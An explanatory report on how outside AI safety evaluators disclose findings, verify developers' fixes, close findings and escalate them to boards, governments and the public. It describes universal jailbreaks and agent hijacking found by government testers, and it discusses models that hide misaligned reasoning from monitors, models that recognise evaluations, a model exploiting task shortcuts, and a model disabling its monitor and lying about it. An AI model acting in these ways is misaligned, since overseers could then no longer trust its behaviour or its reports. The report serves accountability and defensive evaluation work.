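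Anthropic's policies are also uneven. It will generally give other organisations 30 or 45 days, but it asks people who report flaws in its own systems not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has confirmed in writing that they may. It says it fully supports their right to publish, but its policy sets no deadline for its reply. Both companies might reasonably say that their own systems hold more sensitive data than most software, but a simpler explanation is that companies prefer not to be bound by deadlines themselves.

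OpenAI's and Anthropic's security policies don't cover most of what safety evaluators find. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour and directs them elsewhere, while Anthropic gives a separate email address for them. The published rules on acknowledgement and disclosure don't clearly apply to reports sent through these other channels, though the channels may work well.

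In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme that pays outsiders for some safety findings. For example, a researcher can report hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The programme excludes general jailbreaks, but OpenAI also runs private programmes, some of them older, for particular dangers. One offers testers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's biology safeguards. A reproducibility threshold keeps engineers from spending time on flukes, but a threshold of half would exclude the invented safeguard's failures, which occur in only 6 per cent of long conversations and could still do serious harm at scale.

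Longpre and Appel want developers' reward programmes to cover safety flaws as well as security flaws. They also want a reporting system in which researchers can stay anonymous and follow a flaw until the developer has dealt with it. A hired evaluator can't be anonymous, but she would still benefit if the developer had to give every report a reference number and a reply.

### A deadline for the invented finding

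The evaluator and the developer could agree on these dates before testing starts:

- **3 March:** The evaluator sends her written record after the call, and a 60-day period begins.
- **6 March:** The developer acknowledges the record and says whether it has reproduced the failures.
- **10 March:** A public notice names the developer and the model and gives the date of the report and the deadline. If the launch slips, the notice leaves out the model's name.
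- **2 May:** The evaluator publishes a summary of the problem, with the corrected failure rate and the developer's response. She keeps the prompts private.

The developer could have one extension, to 16 May, if it gave a date for the fix and had already reduced the risk. If it repaired the safeguard on 1 April, she could publish the summary as soon as she had checked the repair. She wouldn't need to wait another 30 days, because users of a model on the developer's servers don't have to install anything. Models whose weights people can download are different, since the developer can't recall the copies.

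The choice of sixty days is a judgement. It matches Transluce's usual limit and the one Project Zero applies from February 2027, and it should be enough time to change a safeguard and test it. The contract has to include the deadline because a confidentiality agreement can otherwise override an evaluator's own policy, as Transluce acknowledges in its list of exceptions.

Publishing automatically on 2 May means nobody has to decide to embarrass the developer, so the evaluator doesn't have to weigh each finding against her future access. It also gives the developer's engineers a date they can show to managers who would rather work on the next model.

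The main argument against automatic publication at a deadline is that some flaws will still be dangerous then. Project Zero has argued that publishing a few unfixed software flaws gives attackers little help, because each is usually only one part of a working attack and the rest takes considerable skill to build. That argument doesn't apply to AI safeguards, because someone can copy a successful jailbreak prompt into a chat window. This difference supports publishing a summary of the finding automatically, but not the prompts.

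A fixed deadline can also force publication just before a fix is due. Google and Microsoft clashed over the rigid 90-day limit in 2015, according to Tech Brew, and Project Zero introduced its grace period partly because a vendor's scheduled update had been due two days after a deadline. Vendors also told Silvanovich that a very short deadline could draw engineers away from more serious flaws that had no deadline, or lead companies to stop trying to meet it. AI developers would have the same reasons to object, and those that dislike automatic publication can also refuse to let evaluators test their unreleased models. Software vendors often can't block testing this way, because Project Zero can test many products without their permission.

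The evaluator might also be wrong. If the developer disputes the finding, the summary should include its reasons. If the evaluator withdraws the finding before 2 May, she should publish a short notice of the withdrawal instead. A narrow exception seems justified when even the summary would lead attackers to an unfixed way of causing mass harm. Someone both sides named in the contract could then postpone publication to a new date, which would appear on the public notice.

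## Checking whether a finding was fixed

On 1 April the developer in the invented example tells the evaluator that it has repaired the safeguard. She now has to check whether the repair works. Companies and evaluators have described a few real repairs in enough detail to show what such a check involves.

### Repairs that followed private reports

In July 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing body, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to.

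CAISI first thought the other defences in OpenAI's product made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first assessment, it would have dismissed a serious problem. It reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI made this public in a post on 12 September. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, followed 13 days later with a notice, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The notice credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" but gives no details and refers readers to the companies' own posts, so the one-day figure comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI doesn't mention whether CAISI attacked the repaired product again, though this would have been quick. If nothing had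 changed, an attack that works half the time would have only about a 3 per cent chance of failing five times in a row.

From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and tested again each time OpenAI strengthened them. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards and let them read the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so they could keep testing.

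UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. OpenAI doesn't give the outcome of each report, so readers can't tell whether a few led to nothing. By the end, the testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned. UK AISI judged that the whole system had become substantially stronger. This is good evidence that the risk fell, although here too the public heard it from OpenAI, whose own safeguards had failed.

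Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both organizations access to the company's systems at several stages of development. CyberScoop reports that after one of the government testers' findings, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single weakness. A redesign may also stop related attacks, but it can create new weaknesses, so repeating the original attack would be a poor test of it.

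### What METR's questions changed at Anthropic

The public knows more about a correction that METR prompted in 2025, because both METR and Anthropic described it. Anthropic (2025) had written a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed its argument.

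Part of the argument relied on the model's written reasoning. If a model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing it down, people who read its reasoning have a good chance of catching the plan. But a developer can accidentally make this check unreliable. If training penalises a model for writing about harmful plans, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them.

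METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including several about this kind of training pressure. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic wrote that internal miscommunications about this "became clear only in response to questions from METR". It also changed how it trained its newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says METR's work helped accelerate some changes in its practices, so it might have made them later without METR.

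The new training practice couldn't help Opus 4, which had already been trained the old way. METR still recorded a significant disagreement about this in its final review because it thought Opus 4 might have learned to hide misaligned reasoning.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers against what the company's employees believed. It got permission to interview staff who had not seen the answers, but had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. A single interview is weak evidence, though it is more than most readers of a risk report get.

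An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR notes that some of the 12 published issues were new and that Anthropic also dealt with issues METR had raised in conversation, so the drop of 11 doesn't show how many of the original 23 Anthropic resolved. If METR had numbered its issues, as the evaluator in the invented example did, readers could have followed each one from draft to publication.

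METR and Anthropic both published on 28 October 2025. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text for confidential information but made no changes. Readers therefore have the evaluator's own account of the correction, which they lack for the ChatGPT Agent fix.

For a later Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions separately, which made the changes easier to follow. It later did the same with Anthropic's report on automated research.

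### How often developers document a response

These disclosed cases probably show developers at their best. In November 2026 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published a broader count, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. They reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed down the findings in stages.

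| Group of findings | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | Empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks | 211 |
| Significant findings | Findings that met risk criteria set in advance | 179 |
| Significant findings without a documented response | Findings for which the researchers found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 |

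The last group makes up 86.0 per cent of the significant findings. The other 25 had a documented response. A response counted only if the company took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A general promise to keep improving safety would not have counted.

Using the developers' own frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard was a good choice, because companies can't easily dismiss findings based on them as trivial. Deciding whether a response is proportionate takes more judgement, and careful researchers could disagree about some cases.

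The Belfer Center researchers found documentation that governments had used 40 of the 211 adverse findings (about 19 per cent) in policy, and only one case involved binding action.

The study is limited as evidence about private findings because it counts a quiet fix as no documented response. A developer that repaired a safeguard and told nobody is counted the same as one that ignored the problem. If, hypothetically, developers quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 significant findings, or 57 per cent. The 86 per cent measures how often the public can't see an adequate response, and the share of problems that developers left alone could be much lower.

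The sample also includes only published findings, so it would have excluded the 12 failures in the invented example. The study therefore doesn't show whether developers act on private findings more or less often than on published ones. They may act on private findings more often because evaluators can take them straight to the engineers responsible, as UK AISI did at OpenAI, or less often because no customer or journalist will ask what happened.

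The researchers found that someone who relies on public documents usually can't confirm that a developer dealt with a significant problem. They conclude that formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, which other industries already have, could make developers respond more consistently.

### The same test, before and after

An evaluator checking a fix should start by repeating the test that the safeguard failed, using the same scripts, settings and rule for counting a failure. If any of these change, a lower failure rate may be due to the new test instead of the repair.

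OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what an evaluation report should record, including the model, its reasoning setting, the safeguards, the number of attempts, the budget and the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. These details can change results a great deal. In one of UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. An evaluator who retested a model with the smaller budget could wrongly conclude that it had become safer.

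Scoring matters as much, because a change in scoring can change the result even when the model stays the same. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When reviewers excluded the runs in which the model had exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If the evaluator in our example read every transcript herself in March and has an AI model grade the retest in April, she should have that model grade the March transcripts too.

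Readers also need the earlier result to judge whether a finding was fixed. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that either result can mislead on its own, and find that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards. A hospital that reads "no failures in 300 conversations" can't tell whether the developer repaired something or the test was always easy. It learns much more if it can also read "12 failures in 200 conversations before the repair".

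### Close variants

A developer can pass a repeated test by fixing only the cases in it. Suppose two of the evaluator's 20 scripts caused all 12 failures. An engineer could change the safeguard to detect those two scripts, perhaps without intending so narrow a fix, and the same requests in slightly different words would still get through.

Something similar seems to have happened before the launch of GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI rates as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to the security company Penligent, which summarised the system card, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but UK AISI still expected more testing to uncover similar ones. Each reported attack could have been marked as fixed while the general weakness remained.

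The evaluator therefore needs new scripts that keep what made the old ones work and change the rest. She could alter the wording, the language, the order of the requests and the length of the conversation. The developer shouldn't see these scripts before the retest.

The length of the test conversations is especially important. In early tests with simulated users who had delusions, Claude Opus 4 mostly rebutted the delusions with some tact, and Anthropic found the results largely encouraging. In a larger investigation after release, the model became less reliable as the conversation went on and the user kept insisting. Anthropic then added instructions that it expected to reduce the problem in most cases. If the hypothetical developer made its safeguard hold for 40 messages, a retest with 40-message conversations would miss a failure at message 60.

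The model may also behave well because it detects the test. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model still answered correctly, but 52 per cent of the samples contained clear signs that it had identified the task as a possible alignment evaluation. Apollo found no such signs in comparison samples without the same incentive to underperform. This hardly affects the invented finding, because a classifier that blocks dangerous requests does not recognise tests. It could make a retest of a finding about deception unreliable, so the evaluator should report how often the model seemed to recognise that test.

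### The version people use

A retest should cover the version that users have, with the same safeguard settings. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, xAI said it had released the same model version that went through its final round of safety evaluations. Every developer should likewise be able to say that the version retested is the one it released.

The Decoder reports that UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration issue prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The only outsiders in a position to check therefore could not say whether the last update worked.

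For some findings, testing the public version won't show whether the problem was fixed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. If an evaluator reports that monitors miss some activity by internal agents, she has to retest those monitors inside the company.

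She should then repeat a shorter version of the test after each major update, because retraining can bring an old flaw back. To take an invented figure, suppose each monthly update has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the safeguard again. The chance that it breaks at least once in a year is then 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent.

Checking a fix requires access after the original evaluation has ended. An evaluator should ask for the contract to include a retest, along with her publication rights, because a developer that has just announced a fix has little reason to let her back in to show that it failed.

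### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose the evaluator runs 50 new conversations after the repair and the safeguard holds in all of them. If the repair did nothing and the failure rate is still 6 per cent, the safeguard has a 94 per cent chance of holding in each conversation. The chance that it holds in all 50 is 0.94⁵⁰, so a useless repair would pass this test about 4.5 per cent of the time.

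That calculation treats the original 6 per cent rate as exact. If the true rate was the corrected 3.6 per cent, a fix that had no effect would pass about 16 per cent of the time.

She can also ask how high the failure rate could still be, usually by calculating the 95 per cent upper bound. This is the failure rate at which *n* trials would have only a 5 per cent chance of all being clean, so it is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, it is close to 3 ÷ *n*, an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three.

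| Clean trials in a row | Chance of this result if the rate is still 6% | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 14% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| 300 | Less than 1 in 100 million | 1.0% |

Fifty clean conversations are decent evidence that something improved, but they leave an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the failure rate, the same as the rate the evaluator started with. The evaluator needs about 300 clean conversations to bring the bound near 1 per cent, or about 470 conversations if one of them fails.

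An evaluator checking a fix should decide before she begins how many conversations to run. If she keeps testing until she gets 50 clean conversations in a row, she will eventually get them even if nothing has changed.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of one script are not independent evidence about other scripts. If two scripts, run 10 times each, caused all 12 failures, they failed 60 per cent of the time. Twenty clean runs of those two scripts would be nearly conclusive about them but would provide almost no evidence about others. To estimate what share of similar scripts can break the safeguard, the evaluator has to count scripts rather than runs. If one in ten still can, 30 new scripts would all come out clean about 4 per cent of the time. She would need about 300 different scripts to bring the upper bound near 1 per cent, which is far more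 work than running 20 scripts 15 times each.

Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is acceptable depends on who is using the model. With 10,000 such conversations a day, it would mean about 100 failures daily. A determined attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at a 6 per cent failure rate, and still has about a 40 per cent chance at 1 per cent. OpenAI recommends that reports consider the expected cost of each successful attack, because a low success rate may matter if attackers can afford to keep trying.

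Clean trials, however many, don't show that a safeguard will withstand an attack nobody has tried. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's defences had withstood 198,000 attempts, over more than 1,700 hours of testing, without a universal jailbreak. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.0015 per cent. That result was impressive, but the bound applies only to attacks like those tested, and attackers may use other methods. In February, UK AISI developed a new one, Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

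### Six ways to close a finding

A finding's record should include how it was closed. If "closed" can mean anything from a thorough repair to a decision to accept the problem, later readers will tend to assume the problem was repaired. Six statuses cover most cases.

| State | When it applies | How it might look in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and retested | The problem did not reappear in a retest by someone independent of the repair | The deployed version has no failures in 300 new conversations |
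| Fixed by the developer's word | The developer reports a repair that no outsider has confirmed | An engineer emails that the safeguard now works |
| Reduced | The problem is smaller but still there | The failure rate falls from 6 to 1 per cent |
| Risk accepted | The developer agrees that the problem exists and decides to leave it | A named executive decides against limiting long conversations |
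| Disputed | The two sides disagree about whether the problem is real or how serious it is | The developer rejects the rule for counting failures |
| Overtaken by a new model | The developer has replaced the model that had the problem | A new model launches in July and the old one goes offline |

On the public evidence, the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities and the GPT-5.5 jailbreak both belong under "fixed by the developer's word". OpenAI may be right about both repairs, but the record should give a date by which someone will retest them. Time alone doesn't confirm a repair, so if no retest happens, the entry should stay as it is.

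The finding about OpenAI's biological safeguards fits the "reduced" category, because UK AISI could still get past the safeguards at the end of testing with enough skill and time. A "reduced" entry needs to include the remaining failure rate or, if nobody can measure it, a description of what an attacker would now have to do.

A developer that accepts a risk should give its reason and name the person who decided. Anthropic did part of this in its pilot report. It was least able to rule out the model deliberately leaking the company's proprietary information, but explained that, of the routes to harm it considered, this was also the furthest from direct catastrophic harm. Publishing that reasoning lets readers dispute it. The developer should also set a date to reconsider the risk, because a failure that is tolerable in a weak model may not be in a stronger one.

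A polite summary can easily hide disputes. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write that they largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one, but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting, which was reasonable for a pilot. Marking each of METR's 12 remaining issues as accepted or disputed would have taken perhaps an hour and shown readers where the two organisations still differed.

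The training pressure on Opus 4 comes closest to "overtaken by a new model", since Anthropic changed its practice only for later models. This state is the easiest to abuse, because developers replace models so often that they can wait for almost any finding to qualify. A new model may have the same weakness, particularly if it uses the same safeguard. The evaluator should run the original test on the replacement before anyone closes the finding, and the finding should stay open while customers can still use the old model.

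The developer shouldn't choose a finding's state alone. If the developer marks it "fixed and retested" but the evaluator thinks the retest was too small, the record should include the evaluator's objection and the number of trials. A finding doesn't count as closed while it is in dispute or while nobody has been allowed to test the fix.

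## Taking an unresolved finding to a board, a government or the public

Suppose the developer stops answering the evaluator's messages, or says it has fixed the problem but refuses to let her test the fix. Her finding remains unresolved, and the engineers who received it are no longer any help. The next step is *escalation*, which means taking an unresolved finding to someone with more authority than the team that first received it.

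Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on an escalation route before an assessment begins. The evaluator would report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved concerns to an independent body such as the board, and in exceptional cases to a government. Each recipient is less involved in the launch than the last, but also knows less about the system and takes longer to act.

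### The team and the safety executive

The team that built a safeguard understands it best and can usually fix it fastest. During a pilot at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left some AI agents' activity unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours later, but that METR's public report describes no procedure for handling a refusal.

Most findings should never need to go further than the team that receives them. But that team may also be responsible for the launch date, and an engineer who has promised to ship on Tuesday can sincerely believe that a 6 per cent failure rate can wait. Unless her assessment is continuous, an evaluator on a short contract may not learn that the team did nothing until the next review, possibly months later.

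An evaluator can also write to a named executive, if the developer has one. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and Charnock and colleagues want every developer to make one senior person formally accountable for reviewing findings and overseeing the response. Few companies have described such a job. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail.

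The study graded documents, so a company could have such an officer without having written about the role. Some policies may also have improved since then. Still, an outside evaluator needs a name and an address, which an undocumented role doesn't provide.

Stopping a launch is expensive, and the executive works for the company, so he or she may be overruled. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

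### Boards and trusts

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has strong powers to act on an evaluator's unresolved finding. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee receives regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the company's actions and can halt a model's release, and that the committee's only duty is to the nonprofit's mission.

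Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce first takes disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to a contact at OpenAI. It can then take them to OpenAI's executives and this committee, and if that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. Without this direct route, a manager could decide which complaints the board hears about.

The clause mainly covers disputes about how the assessment is run. Transluce doesn't mention a dispute over whether OpenAI has fixed a safety problem, although "concerns" could include one. The committee will at least learn of the problem from the unredacted findings, which also cover internal-only models.

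Under that arrangement, the committee could learn of a problem late or not at all. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so if Transluce waited for its final report, the committee might not learn until January of a problem found in the first week. If nobody wrote up a remark made on a call, it probably won't be in the report. The terms Transluce has described also don't oblige the committee to reply. An evaluator negotiating a similar agreement should ask for the right to send urgent findings straight to the committee and for a written answer by a fixed date.

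Anthropic's counterpart is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Charnock and colleagues name it as a possible recipient for serious or unresolved concerns. Choosing directors gives the trustees real power, but it works too slowly to be much use against a launch next week. An evaluator with an urgent finding would probably do better to write to Anthropic's board and copy in the trustees, so that they know what the directors have been told.

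Board members get most of their information from management, and few could judge 12 transcripts themselves. They also can't look at every finding. Charnock and colleagues say that escalation needs clear thresholds but don't say what those should be. Without a threshold in the contract, a developer can call any letter to the board premature, and an evaluator who dislikes conflict can always persuade herself to wait.

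### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee. The committee should receive the auditors' reports and ensure the company fixes the problems they identify.

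This promise helps an evaluator who holds the external role. Her report should reach the board committee even if nothing has gone wrong yet, and somebody there should make sure the company acts on it. The accord doesn't provide for sending her report to the government.

But nobody can enforce the promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported that day, in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, that its scope and enforcement were unclear. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. They quote the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

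The document is probably most useful to an evaluator as a bargaining tool. If a company's lawyers refuse to let her write to the board, she can point out that one of the company's leaders signed it, and that it says the board should get her report.

### What the law sends to governments

A private finding that has caused no incident mostly falls outside the reporting laws. The table gives the position in December 2026.

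| Rule | Status | Must a finding that caused no incident be reported? | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not as an incident; a summary of internal risks may reflect it | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that signed it | Sometimes, if it is in an evaluator's written report and confidentiality terms allow | The EU's AI Office |
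| New York's RAISE Act | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 | Probably not | The state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Not under the audit duty, though an auditor may come across it | An auditor hired by the developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes in principle, if it comes from the external auditor | A committee of the developer's board |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines four kinds of incident, three of which require harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The invented evaluator's 12 failures hurt nobody, so they don't fit any of those three.

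The fourth kind, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But the law excludes deception that happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If an evaluator builds a test that encourages a model to switch off its monitor, and the model does so and lies about it, the developer doesn't have to report it. The developer might well have to report the same behavior if it happened during ordinary work inside the company.

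A decent argument for the exclusion is that testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a developer that had to report every time they succeeded would have a reason to invite fewer testers. But the exclusion also means that the state learns about the most worrying kind of deception only after it has appeared outside the test, even if a tester warned the developer months earlier.

SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A finding about an internal-only model could reach the state this way even if the evaluator's contract forbids her to publish it. But the developer writes the summary and can leave out who found the problem and how bad it was.

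When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A sentence naming the evaluator could satisfy that last requirement. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could recover the redacted passages later.

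The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be the most useful provision for an evaluator. It doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the invented developer praised its safeguard in the system card a week after the evaluator's email, it would have a much harder time arguing that it acted in good faith. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, but a public finding that it misled people would do it more harm.

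An evaluator could also report a critical safety incident as a member of the public. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from anyone else. The evaluator would also have to explain why her finding qualifies as an incident, and usually it doesn't. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office will produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so it won't help a hospital find out about one unreliable safeguard.

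New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, starting in January. The final version borrows heavily from California's law, so a failure that occurs only in a test will probably not count as an incident in New York either.

The European rules come closest to covering a private finding. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but these again involve harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, which goes further. As Charnock and colleagues note, the code requires signatories to ensure that qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model. This report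 should include the outside evaluators' available reports, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

A written finding may reach the European Commission's AI Office before any harm occurs. An evaluator should check that her contract lets the developer pass her report on, because an ordinary confidentiality clause could prevent it. The Commission can act on the report because, since August 2026, it has had the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

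OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out one process for meeting both the Californian and the European requirements. It applies to the models OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. Those frameworks must describe how developers use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. A thorough auditor could ask for a list of outside findings and evidence of what happened to each, but an auditor could also just check that the framework exists and mentions third parties. Because the audits are yearly, a finding made just after one could wait almost 12 months for the next, and the developer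 may have replaced the model twice by then.

An evaluator can still go to a government voluntarily if her contract allows it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the contract name a body to which she can send a tailored, largely unredacted report, but only in cases such as potential violations of the law or imminent threats to safety. They expect this to be hard to obtain while assessments are voluntary, since developers may refuse to host someone who can report them. That worry is fair and supports setting a high threshold in writing. It is a weaker reason to have no route at all, because governments most need to hear about developers that would ignore both their safety executive and their board.

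### Whom whistleblower law protects

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. According to the California Legislature's digest of the law, a developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

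A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include the engineer who took the hypothetical evaluator's call, but not the evaluator, who works for somebody else, or a freelance red-teamer. If the developer ended the evaluator's access because she wrote to the attorney general, this law would give her no claim against the developer.

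European law offers more protection. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects employees, self-employed people, and those who work for contractors and suppliers. An evaluator testing a model for a European client would probably qualify. But the directive protects reports about breaches of the law, and an unreliable safeguard doesn't necessarily break the law. The directive also may not protect an American evaluator at an American company.

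Charnock and colleagues therefore want the contract to fill the gap. It should preserve any existing whistleblowing rights, exempt reports to the authorities from confidentiality, and forbid retaliation by either the developer or the evaluator's own employer. A small evaluation organisation that hopes to be invited back has its own reasons to discourage an employee who keeps pressing a concern. Charnock and colleagues concede that such clauses add legal risk for developers and that it is hard to define which concerns the clauses should cover.

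### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees take risks too when they talk to evaluators. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

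The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

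On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied any foul play in their dealings with METR, and denied leaking to a news site concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Each also described their own dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

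Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

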